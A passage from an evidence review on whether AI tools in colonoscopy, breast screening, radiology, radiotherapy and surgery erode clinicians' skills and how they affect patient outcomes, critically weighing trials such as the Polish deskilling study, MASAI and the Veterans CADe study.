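The later patients were a little younger, which lowers the detection rate, and included more men, which raises it. Adjusting for recorded differences like these barely changed the odds ratio (from 0.70 to 0.69), so they don't explain the drop, but unrecorded differences might. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People who had been able to wait may have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for referral was unknown for 37% of the patients. The doctors may also have been rushing, though with screening suspended, their total workload may have grown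 less than the number of examinations in the study. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to settle this.

The number of advanced adenomas, the ones closest to becoming cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination. Margondai and colleagues think this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But advanced adenomas tend to be large, and a less attentive doctor would miss the small ones first, so the steady number is weaker evidence against a loss of skill than it seems. It does suggest that whatever the doctors lost may have mattered less to patients than a six-point fall implies.

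The number of adenomas found per patient also fits a change in the patients slightly better than a change in the doctors. Patients with at least one adenoma had 1.91 on average before the software and 1.92 after. If doctors had been missing more adenomas everywhere, they should also have found fewer in patients with several. The interval around that comparison is wide, about a third of an adenoma either way, so this is only a hint.

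The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, and chance could easily explain the men's change. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean. A group that scores unusually high for three months has probably been a bit lucky, and will tend to score lower in the next three with or without AI.

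The most puzzling result is that, with the software on, the doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of examinations (186 of 734), a lower rate than they had achieved without it the previous autumn. Randomised trials had led people to expect a rise of about eight points. One possible explanation is that the winter patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower both the aided and unaided rates for reasons unrelated to skill, while the software still added about three points. Another is that the doctors had become less watchful whether or not the software was on, in which case it would have made up for about half of the loss. The figures are consistent with both explanations, and the three-point gap between aided and unaided examinations is small enough to be chance.

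Even if the drop is real and the software caused it, it looks more like a lapse of attention than a lost skill. The doctors did 47% of their later examinations without the software, so they had plenty of unaided practice, and abilities built over decades rarely vanish in three months. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in so short a time. They use this argument to rule out other trends, but it also counts against deskilling. They attribute the drop to regular users of AI becoming less motivated and focused when it is off, which concerns effort rather than skill.

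Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest a kinder reading they call skill reallocation, in which doctors give less attention to each frame and more to exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. This could happen, but the doctors in the Polish study found no more advanced adenomas than before, so there is no sign that they gained anything in exchange. In the same correspondence, Budzyń and colleagues wrote that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses and that definitive conclusions would need proper trials.

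### Taking the software away again

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test in Norway. Mori, a researcher in Oslo, also worked on the earlier study. Thirteen endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. Six were experienced, with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp that they judged by eye to be at least 5 mm.

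| Group and measure | Before AI | AI period, software on | AI period, software off | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | – |
| Norway, experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | – | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | – | 36.3% |

For the experienced Norwegians, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Pedersen and colleagues report seeing neither upskilling nor deskilling. That is a fair summary, but the interval is also compatible with a fairly large loss, and it overlaps with the Polish interval (0.53 to 0.89). Both studies are compatible with a true odds ratio of 0.8, for example, which would lower a doctor's rate from 28.4% to about 24%. If the true effects in the two countries were identical, estimates this far apart would occur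 by chance about 7% of the time.

The studies also measured different things. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size but not sessile serrated lesions, a flat type of growth that can also become cancer. The Norwegian rate included those lesions but excluded anything under 5 mm. If doctors who are used to AI miss more tiny adenomas but no more of anything else, the Polish rate would fall while the Norwegian rate stayed the same. This would also fit the unchanged number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

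The studies also differ in timing, which is the difference Pedersen and colleagues stress. The Polish doctors worked without the software on some days and with it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Doctors who switch back and forth may partly wait for the software's boxes on days without it, and this habit could fade once the boxes are gone for good. The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against lasting deskilling, but it is little evidence about hospitals where doctors use the tool intermittently.

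Two weaknesses make the trial less reassuring. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may have hardly relied on it, in which case losing it would have little effect. Every doctor also went through the phases in the same order, with no comparison group, so the trial can't separate the software's effect from any general trend. One experienced doctor's result fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, although the second did only 47 examinations in the last phase.

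### Three years in Yokohama

Results from Japan are more encouraging. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists at one hospital from 2021 to 2023. The hospital had CADe in half of its examination rooms, so the doctors worked both with and without it throughout. There were 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The analysis covered 4,712 examinations, matched so that patients in the two kinds of room were similar.

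The researchers grouped the doctors by whether their ADR was above or below 25% before the software arrived, and kept a running score of their unaided examinations against a set standard. The doctors who had started above 25% got better at unaided detection over the three years. Those who had started below it changed little. This is roughly what one would expect if doctors learn from the boxes the software draws only when they can already see why it drew them.

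Good endoscopists might have improved over the three years even without the software. Pedersen and colleagues raise this objection, which is serious because the study had no group of doctors who never used the software. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the findings but notes that the research team included developers of the CADe system.

The study has also started an argument about how the software affects doctors' attention while it is on. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, note that doctors found more invasive cancers without the software, and suggest that boxes around trivial growths distract doctors from dangerous ones. The *Reply to Henry and East* gives the counts as 31 cancers without the software and 16 with it, and attributes the gap to unmeasured differences between the patients. The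 reply is probably right about much of the gap, because the cancers averaged 2 cm across and are hard to overlook at that size, with or without a box. High-grade adenomas differed less than the published rates of 4.6% and 3.0% suggest. The counts were 79 and 72 in equal-sized groups, so the rates are apparently shares of all the growths found, and the software adds many small ones to that total.

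A Canadian group asked whether doctors learn from a different kind of software, which tells them whether a polyp is an adenoma or harmless. In *Upskilling of optical diagnosis performance over time with computer assisted diagnosis use*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) compared 30 endoscopists' judgments of 2,855 polyps with laboratory results. With the software, the odds of a correct judgment rose by 3.4% a month over four years, or about 50% a year. Without it, they rose by 1.1% a month, which was not statistically significant. Oleksiw and colleagues see this as evidence of upskilling. But doctors who improve only when the software is on may just have learned when to trust it, a skill they can't use without it. Unaided performance is the relevant measure of deskilling, and it did not decline.

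### Trainees

Many doctors worry more about never-skilling, where trainees never learn a skill, than about deskilling. In *AI made me a better doctor. It’s made medicine students worse*, Bedard writes that she feels able to use AI all the time because she is confident that she has mastered what doctors do. Her students have not yet mastered it.

The very limited evidence on trainees in colonoscopy points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six newly trained endoscopists in Poland. Three had learned with CADe and three without, each over at least 500 supervised examinations. In the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then did without AI, those who had trained with it found an adenoma in 35.5% of patients, against 30.3% for the others, and serrated growths in 12.5%, against 7.1%.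 They also spent nearly a minute longer on the inspection, and the researchers think frequent alerts had taught them to look thoroughly.

This would be an excellent result if it held up, but the study compares only three trainees with three others. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%. If a trainee's rate typically differs from the average by five points, two groups of three with identical training would differ by five or more points about one time in five. The 6,000 patients make each doctor's figures precise, but they don't reduce the variation between doctors.

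In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software and fewer once they stopped using it. Their 36.3% in the last phase is weak evidence of a partial gain, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in that phase. After adjustment for which doctors did the examinations, the odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues interpreted this as no lasting effect. A more worrying possibility is that young doctors should have improved over those two years anyway, and the software held them back. Only a comparison group of trainees without the software could show whether that happened.

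### Radiology and radiotherapy

Radiology has used marking software for longer, but has little direct evidence on lasting skill. In *Upskilling or deskilling?*, Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025) had eight residents score lung damage on 150 chest X-rays with no AI, with AI on request and with AI built in. This comparison is a good way to learn how trainees work with a tool, but measuring the skill they keep after years of using it would take a much longer study. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, found no direct evidence of deskilling in their field.

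How much practice radiologists lose to AI probably depends on when they see its marks on a scan. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of software that finds lung nodules on CT scans, argues that radiologists preserve their skills if they read the scan before seeing the marks. Those who see the marks from the start cannot read the scan without being influenced by them. In the pooled studies, reading first added about 78 seconds per scan, but the difference was not statistically significant. The possible extra time gives busy departments a reason to show the marks from the start.

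The account that most closely describes fading intuition comes from radiotherapy, where staff plan how to aim radiation at a tumour. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a clinic that used an AI planning system called RadPlan. Staff first spoke of "rusty intuitions" and later of getting noticeably worse at planning by hand and checking plans. Some deferred to the system even when their experience suggested otherwise. These are self-reports, and nobody tested the staff against an earlier baseline. Still, they noticed their intuition fading before their more measurable skills, as one would expect if intuition needs constant practice.

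Experiments outside medicine mostly find some harm once the AI is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had AI help with 12 fraction problems then solved fewer problems alone, and gave up more often, than people who had no help. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a school trial in which unrestricted AI hurt pupils' later performance in maths without it, while a version that guided them through the work largely avoided this harm. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that software engineers who had used AI for a task scored 50% on a quiz about it, against 67% for those who hadn't. The pupils and engineers were learning something new, so their results bear more on trainees than on experienced clinicians. The fraction problems tested a skill people already had, but only immediately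 after the help ended, so the drop may reflect reduced effort more than lost skill.

### What a decisive study would measure

Among the colonoscopy studies, only Orzeszko and colleagues compared doctors who had used AI with doctors who had not, and they had just three trainees on each side. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out why this comparison matters. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them medical, and found that only 51 dealt with the way people change as they keep using a tool. They define the quantity that the deskilling debate is about:

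*skilling effect = results of people who used the tool until now and have just lost it − results of people who never had it*

Researchers must measure both groups at the same time. A negative value means deskilling, and a positive one means users learned something from the tool.

Many trials instead randomise each decision, so the same doctor has the tool for one patient and not for the next. This works for drugs because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient. But if using the tool changes how doctors decide without it, their unaided decisions are no longer a fair comparison.

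The Polish numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the whole drop was due to AI. A trial comparing days with and without the software would find detection rates of 25.3% and 22.4%, a gain of 2.9 points. Yet doctors who had never used the software would have found adenomas in 28.4% of patients, so introducing it would have lowered detection by 3.1 points. Now suppose instead that the winter patients just had fewer adenomas, and that doctors who had never used the software would also have managed 22.4%. The software would then have had no effect on skill, and the 2.9-point gain would be real. Its true effect depends on what doctors who had never used it would have found that winter, which nobody measured. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials of CADe may have overstated its benefit because using it may have worsened doctors' unassisted performance.

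Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that would supply the missing number. Researchers randomly assign clinicians to use the tool throughout, never use it, start using it at staggered times, or stop using it at staggered times. Changes in the patients or the workload then affect every group alike. However, fewer clinicians are available for any one comparison, so they suggest that a simpler trial may be preferable when only a few can take part.

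The skilling effect is measured immediately after the tool is removed, so it would combine lost skill with lapsed attention. But clinicians who stop using the tool early remain in the trial, so researchers could keep tracking them. A quick recovery would suggest lapsed attention, and a slow one would suggest lost skill. Studying never-skilling, the failure to develop a skill in the first place, would require random assignment at the start of training.

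Such a study would have to be large. Reliably detecting a fall in ADR from 28.4% to 24% would take about 1,600 examinations in each group even if every examination were independent. Results from the same doctor resemble each other, so the real number would be several times higher. The study should also record inspection time and count small, advanced and serrated growths separately, because part of the disagreement among existing studies is over which growths to count.

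Even then, the trial would measure detection, which reflects intuition only indirectly. To test intuition, researchers could show clinicians recordings before and after they use the tool for a year, including some in which the software misses something odd, and ask them to speak up whenever anything bothers them. This would be cheap compared with the trial.

### Whether a lost skill matters

Some doctors think the loss of skills would hardly matter. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, the technology can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI to calculators and autopilot.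 They argue that people can practise part of a job less if a tool does it reliably, provided that institutions preserve the abilities needed when the tool is absent, degraded or misleading.

The argument depends mostly on that proviso. Surgeons needed to be able to open an abdomen only if the newer method failed, and engineers could make failures rarer and easier to fix. But clinicians need to be able to notice an AI tool's mistakes even while it appears to be working normally. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* makes this point about trainees, who may never acquire the unaided competence they need to recognise those mistakes.

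The value of the skill depends on how good the tool is. Orzeszko and colleagues cite an estimate that a single colonoscopy misses about 26 of every 100 adenomas. Suppose software marks 90 of the 100 and the doctor accepts every mark. Of the other ten, a doctor with sharp skills finds five and a doctor whose skills have faded finds three. With the software, the doctor with faded skills finds 93 in total, two fewer than the sharp doctor but far more than the roughly 74 that a skilled doctor finds alone. If a tool that good is always switched on, it would make no sense to give it up to protect the skill.

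This could reverse if the tool is sometimes unavailable or if its misses are unusually dangerous. Without the tool, patients depend on clinicians' faded skills, as in the Polish examinations on days without AI. A dosimetrist at the radiotherapy clinic feared that a single week without RadPlan would leave the staff unable to cope. Missing two 3 mm adenomas is a small matter compared with missing two flat growths that are developing into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues agree with their critics that deskilling could be worse for sessile serrated lesions, which take more effort to see.

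Clinicians who keep their skills may still not use them when they work with AI. When the experienced mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study read alone, they found most of the cancers that the AI had missed, but they found far fewer when they read with the AI. A hospital that runs regular sessions with the tool switched off might keep its clinicians' skills sharp and still have them miss things when the tool is on.

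A second AI system could do some of the checking, and may eventually do it better than people, but it would tend to make the same mistakes as the first unless it learned from different data. During an operation, the surgeon already has a separate source of information in the feel and movement of the tissue. If an AI overlay mislabels a duct in a patient with unusual anatomy, the surgeon's sense that something is off may be the only warning. Bile duct injuries happen in about one in 1,000 gallbladder operations, so a surgeon who has come to rely on the overlay could go for years without finding out whether that sense still works.

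## What happens to patients when AI tools are in use

A tool that masks some of a clinician's hunches can still benefit patients if it catches more problems than it causes clinicians to miss. Trials of tools in everyday use measure this net effect, because their results include anything the tool made clinicians miss. In breast screening, the net effect is good. In colonoscopy, doctors find more growths with the software, but nobody knows yet whether this prevents deaths.

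### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines the two papers' results, with interval cancers calculated from the published rates.

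| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers in the group, including interval cancers, that were found at screening. It rose without more false alarms and with 44% fewer readings, the same reduction as in the interim results.

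The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more interval cancers in exchange for the lighter workload. MASAI therefore shows that the AI-supported method is not much worse on this measure and suggests that it may be better.

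Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since only 11 fewer were found later. Two randomised groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers, yet 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Chance may explain some of that gap. The rest would be cancers diagnosed earlier because of the AI, which helps women whose cancers would have become dangerous but harms those whose cancers would never have caused trouble. The extra invasive cancers were mainly small and had not reached the lymph nodes. In situ cancers, which have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue, rose from 45 to 68, and about half of that increase was high-grade. The next screening rounds should help to explain the gap, because a group whose cancers were found early should have fewer left to find.

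Interval cancers in the AI group were, if anything, less threatening than those in the comparison group. In the AI group, 75 were invasive and 38 were larger than 2 cm, against 89 and 48 in the comparison group. If the tool had led radiologists to miss aggressive cancers more often than it helped find them, these counts should have been higher in the AI group.

### How the AI fitted into the reading

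In the MASAI trial, AI software determined how many radiologists read each examination, as well as marking some of the images. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues on the first 80,000 women, describes the procedure. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists could see the score throughout, but they first looked at the images without marks. The software then showed marks only on examinations scoring 8 or above, so about 70% never had any. The radiologists always made the final decision.

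This arrangement assigned the second reader to the women who had most of the cancers. The 7% of women in the AI group who scored 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers found at screening.

The researchers also tried to use automation bias to their advantage. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a woman was at low risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew she was at high risk. This reasoning is sound, because one examination in 14 led to a cancer diagnosis at a score of 10, compared with about one in 5,000 at scores of 1 to 7. The same faint shadow is therefore far more suspicious at the higher score.

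Radiologists used their own judgment alongside the AI's risk score. The researchers had told them to recall every woman in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled only 189 of 490, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They also found six cancers among the 30,464 women with low scores, from 1 to 7. Those six are the closest the trial comes to showing that a radiologist's intuition outperformed the AI, although some of the women may have been recalled because they had reported a lump.

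Lång and colleagues concluded from the unchanged false-positive rate that the AI had not introduced a harmful automation bias. But automation bias can also lead a radiologist to dismiss a cancer because the software did not flag it, and the false-positive rate doesn't measure that. Interval cancers are a better test, and the final results are reassuring for the group as a whole. The interim report also warns that over-reliance could grow with time, and enrolment lasted only 20 months. All the scans were read at one centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. A service with less experienced readers might do worse.

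MASAI also can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone.

### Colonoscopy in trials and in ordinary hospitals

Dozens of randomised trials have compared colonoscopy with and without computer-aided detection (CADe). The American Gastroenterological Association's guideline panel (AGA, 2025) estimated the pooled gain in adenoma detection rate (ADR) at 8 percentage points (95% interval 6 to 10). For advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions, which matter more, the gain was 2 points (0 to 4). *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found that the three best-supported systems raised ADR by 15% to 26% in relative terms.

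Studies in everyday practice had mostly failed to reproduce these gains. Doctors in a trial know someone is watching them, and may search more carefully or use the tool more faithfully than usual.

The largest test outside those conditions comes from the US Veterans Health Administration. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly chosen facilities that received GI Genius, a CADe system, with 97 that did not, using over 334,000 colonoscopies. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others, a net gain of about five percentage points.

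The Veterans study compared facilities that had the devices with facilities that did not. At those with the devices, the researchers counted colonoscopies whether or not the doctor had switched the software on, so the five-point difference already accounts for any lapse in unaided examinations. This makes the result more informative about masking than many patient-by-patient trials, which overstate the benefit if doctors grow less watchful without the software. The study can't show whether there was a lapse or how large it was.

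GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that adenoma detection rates improved in all five groups of endoscopists, grouped by their earlier rates. Dominitz told the outlet that he had expected weaker detectors to benefit more, but even doctors who started above 65% improved. Among those who started below 40%, 55% reached that benchmark with the software available, compared with 20% at the control facilities, who improved without the tool.

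The software did not significantly raise detection of sessile serrated lesions or of cancers, and the researchers had no data on the size of the adenomas. In a survey of 124 participating endoscopists, half felt that the software raised too many false alarms and a quarter worried about relying on it too much. The Veterans Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, which will make the effects of long-term use harder to measure because no facilities without the devices will be left for comparison.

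### Do good endoscopists gain less?

Several smaller trials suggest that skilled endoscopists gain little from AI. The table shows the adenoma detection rate (ADR) in two trials from 2026, both with a mix of patients. The figures for Taiwan's senior doctors, and the intervals for both Taiwanese groups, were calculated from the published counts.

| Endoscopists | Without software | With software | Gain in points (95% interval) |
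|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, all with over 10 years' experience | 32.9% | 34.5% | 1.6 (−4.5 to 7.7) |
| Taiwan, senior (2,000 or more colonoscopies) | 55.4% | 58.7% | 3.3 (−3.0 to 9.6) |
| Taiwan, junior (fewer than 2,000) | 47.9% | 58.0% | 10.1 (0.4 to 19.8) |

The German trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026), had ten endoscopists and 914 patients and was designed to detect a gain of nine points. The researchers calculate that confirming a gain as small as the one they saw would take more than 6,000 patients in each group. The trial's confidence interval easily includes the five points found among the Veterans, so the two studies don't conflict.

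*Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Taiwanese trial at four hospitals with unusually high detection rates. The software raised junior doctors to about the level of their seniors. Juniors gained ten points and seniors gained three, but that difference could be chance because the junior group had only about 400 patients.

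Other evidence is similarly thin. GI & Hepatology News' *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* covers a trial at expert centres in patients with this inherited condition, which raises the risk of bowel cancer. Trainees and other less-experienced doctors seem to benefit. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled five trials and found a gain in detection of 6.9 points, close to the gain among endoscopists in general. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy* (Downes, Dadswell and colleagues, 2026), a review for England's health technology assessor NICE, could draw no robust conclusion about the effect of endoscopists' experience.

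The Veterans study is hundreds of times larger than the German and Taiwanese trials, so it should carry most of the weight. Good endoscopists probably find more adenomas with the software, but it is harder to say whether the extra adenomas matter.

### Tiny growths and rare deaths

Most adenomas are small, and small ones are the easiest to miss. Suppose a group of patients has 80 small adenomas and 20 larger ones, and doctors working alone miss 24 of the small ones and two of the larger ones. Software that finds half of the missed adenomas of each size will add 12 small ones and one larger one.

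Trials have also found that doctors using AI software detect more adenomas during colonoscopy, but few or no additional advanced ones. In Taiwan, doctors using the software found 0.21 more adenomas per colonoscopy, and about three-quarters of that increase was adenomas of 5 mm or less. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed (0.26 per colonoscopy against 0.24). *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* pooled seven trials of the system that the Veterans facilities used. The adenoma detection rate was 12% higher in relative terms with the system. The rate for advanced adenomas, which three of the trials reported, was 1% higher, with an uncertainty interval from 10% lower to 13% higher.

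A tiny adenoma can still grow into a cancer, so removing it may prevent one many years later. Supporters also point to an established association, cited by Hsu and colleagues, in which each extra percentage point in a doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) goes with about a 3% lower risk of a cancer appearing between colonoscopies. But that association comes from comparing doctors. A doctor with a high ADR is probably thorough in every way, and finds flat lesions and large ones behind folds as well as tiny polyps. Software can raise a doctor's ADR by drawing boxes around tiny polyps without making the doctor more thorough.

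The AGA panel estimated that using CADe would prevent 11 bowel cancers and two deaths per 10,000 people. It would also lead 635 more people to have more frequent colonoscopies, which is more than 300 for each death avoided. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for these estimates as very low and made no recommendation for or against the software. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) made a weak recommendation in favour, and Lux and colleagues note that the *British Medical Journal*'s guideline recommended against it. These bodies disagree mainly about whether a small and uncertain benefit is worth the extra procedures.

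No trial has shown that CADe reduces deaths, because such a trial would have to be very large and long. If 20 in 10,000 people would die of bowel cancer without the software and 18 with it, a trial would need roughly 750,000 people in each group, followed for years, to detect the difference reliably. Even the benefit of colonoscopy is hard to demonstrate in a trial. GI & Hepatology News' *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years* describes a trial of 84,583 people in which an invitation to a single colonoscopy reduced cancers but did not significantly reduce deaths.

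ACCEPT, a large European trial, will track cancers and deaths among patients. According to the University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes*, it began in Poland in November 2021 and had 10,000 participants by April 2024. For now, the evidence on cancers is weak. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC* describes an analysis of more than three million US colonoscopies that found fewer cancers between examinations in 2022–2025 than in 2015–2019. That comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from other changes between the two periods.

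### An assistant in ordinary clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a test of AI Consult, an assistant that uses a language model, at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi. The assistant checked clinicians' entries during a visit and alerted them when it detected a likely mistake, so clinicians usually formed their own view first. The study, a partnership between Penda Health and OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

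That is a better result than physicians got from GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases, perhaps because the assistant gave feedback without being asked. But patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly. The reviewers also judged care from the written record, so an assistant that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes would make their care look better even if the care itself had not changed. The record would also omit any worry that a clinician dropped after an alert and never wrote down.

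### What an average hides

A trial that examines each patient once can report only a net figure:

*net gain = cases the tool rescued − cases the tool lost*

A rescued case is one that the clinician would have got wrong alone but got right with the tool, and a lost case is the reverse. The 76 extra cancers detected in MASAI could reflect 76 rescues and no losses, or 100 rescues and 24 losses. The second possibility would still justify using the tool, but it would mean that 24 women had cancers missed that a radiologist working alone would have caught, and that a better design might have prevented some of those misses.

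The German colonoscopy trial shows how an average can conceal a change like this. Doctors found almost the same number of adenomas in the two groups, 264 without the software and 261 with it. But 193 of those found with the software were smaller than 6 mm, compared with 162 without it, and only 66 were known to be larger, compared with 98. The kind of distraction that Henry and East describe would produce this pattern. Luck could too, because one group may have had more large adenomas, and a few patients with several each can shift the totals. Luck is the better guess because the pooled trials show no fall in advanced adenomas.

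Researchers can separate rescues from losses with a randomised trial that runs the software on every patient but shows its output to clinicians in only one group. They then pick out the patients for whom the software was wrong and compare how often clinicians in each group were right. Randomisation makes these patients alike in both groups, because the software would make the same kinds of mistake in each. If the clinicians who never saw the output did better, the difference is the harm the software did when it was wrong. The planted-error experiments that include an unaided reading make the same comparison, but with artificial cases and error rates.

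The method requires knowing the right answer even when everyone missed it. Breast screening mostly meets this requirement by counting interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. In colonoscopy, a polyp that nobody saw leaves no record, so researchers need a second examination to find it. Some small trials examine patients twice in a row, and Downes and colleagues found that software cut the share of adenomas missed by roughly a third to a half. This average does not show whether doctors using the software missed more of the adenomas it failed to mark.

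None of the trials described here includes a count of lost cases among its main results. MASAI came close to collecting one, because its radiologists looked at each image before they saw any marks. A record of their initial judgments would have shown each time the marks changed a radiologist's mind and whether the change was for the better, but the interim report does not include such a record.

MASAI could still provide the other comparison. The researchers did not run the software on the control group's mammograms, but they planned to store the trial's images and reanalyse them with newer algorithms. Running the original version on the control images would show which cancers it would have scored as low risk, and how many of those cancers two radiologists had caught without AI. Women with low scores in the AI group had only one reader, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the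 score from the effect of losing the second reader. It would probably also rest on fewer than 100 cancers in each group, which is enough to reveal a large drop in detection but not a small one.

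## AI in the operating room and how it fails

Surgery does not yet have AI trials comparable to the large screening trials. Most studies of AI in the operating room measure accuracy on recorded video, and only a few small ones cover live operations. In gallbladder removal, software can match expert surgeons on an important safety check in easy cases, but nobody has shown that it prevents injuries.

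Khaleej Times' *'We want to redefine surgery'* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi has connected 60 operating rooms to a Johnson & Johnson platform that searches surgical video for patterns linked to bleeding and other complications and alerts surgeons in real time. A clinical trial will run alongside the programme, so surgeons may get the alerts before anyone knows whether they help.

### What the software does during a gallbladder removal

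The main AI functions all use live video from the laparoscope, the camera surgeons use to see during keyhole surgery. Developers train a model on hand-labelled frames from past operations, and the model then labels new frames as they arrive.

Step recognition identifies the stage of the operation, such as clearing fat from around the ducts or peeling the gallbladder off the liver. The surgeon may see a caption or nothing at all, because the label is often meant for someone else, such as a nurse, who can use it to have the next instrument ready. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes a commercial product, Touch Surgery, that annotates the recording and emails it to the surgeon five minutes after the operation. Surgeons already know which step they are on, so a wrong label is unlikely to hide anything from them.

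Zone marking is riskier because it suggests where to dissect. The surgeon sees coloured areas on the video, usually green for safe tissue and red for dangerous tissue. The model learns to colour these zones from video frames marked by experienced surgeons, so the colours reflect expert opinion. The *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures* reports a study by Protserov and colleagues on 314 operations. One of their models covered 82% of the area that the experts had marked as safe, but only 48% of the area it coloured as safe lay inside the experts' zone.

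Extra green matters little at the blurred edge of the zone, where experts would disagree with each other anyway, but it matters a great deal if it covers the common bile duct. Both errors count the same in an overlap score.

The training data are also limited. Sonoda, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, used 73 videos to train a system that marks an "alert zone" over the tissue that carries the main bile duct. They intended it particularly for operations by trainees. At one bile duct injury per 1,000 operations, 73 videos have about a 7% chance of including one. The model can learn where the danger usually lies, but its training videos probably included no example of the injury it is meant to prevent.

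The figures for zone marking all come from recorded video. They measure how well software reproduces an expert's marking, but they don't show that surgeons cut more safely with it.

### The critical view of safety

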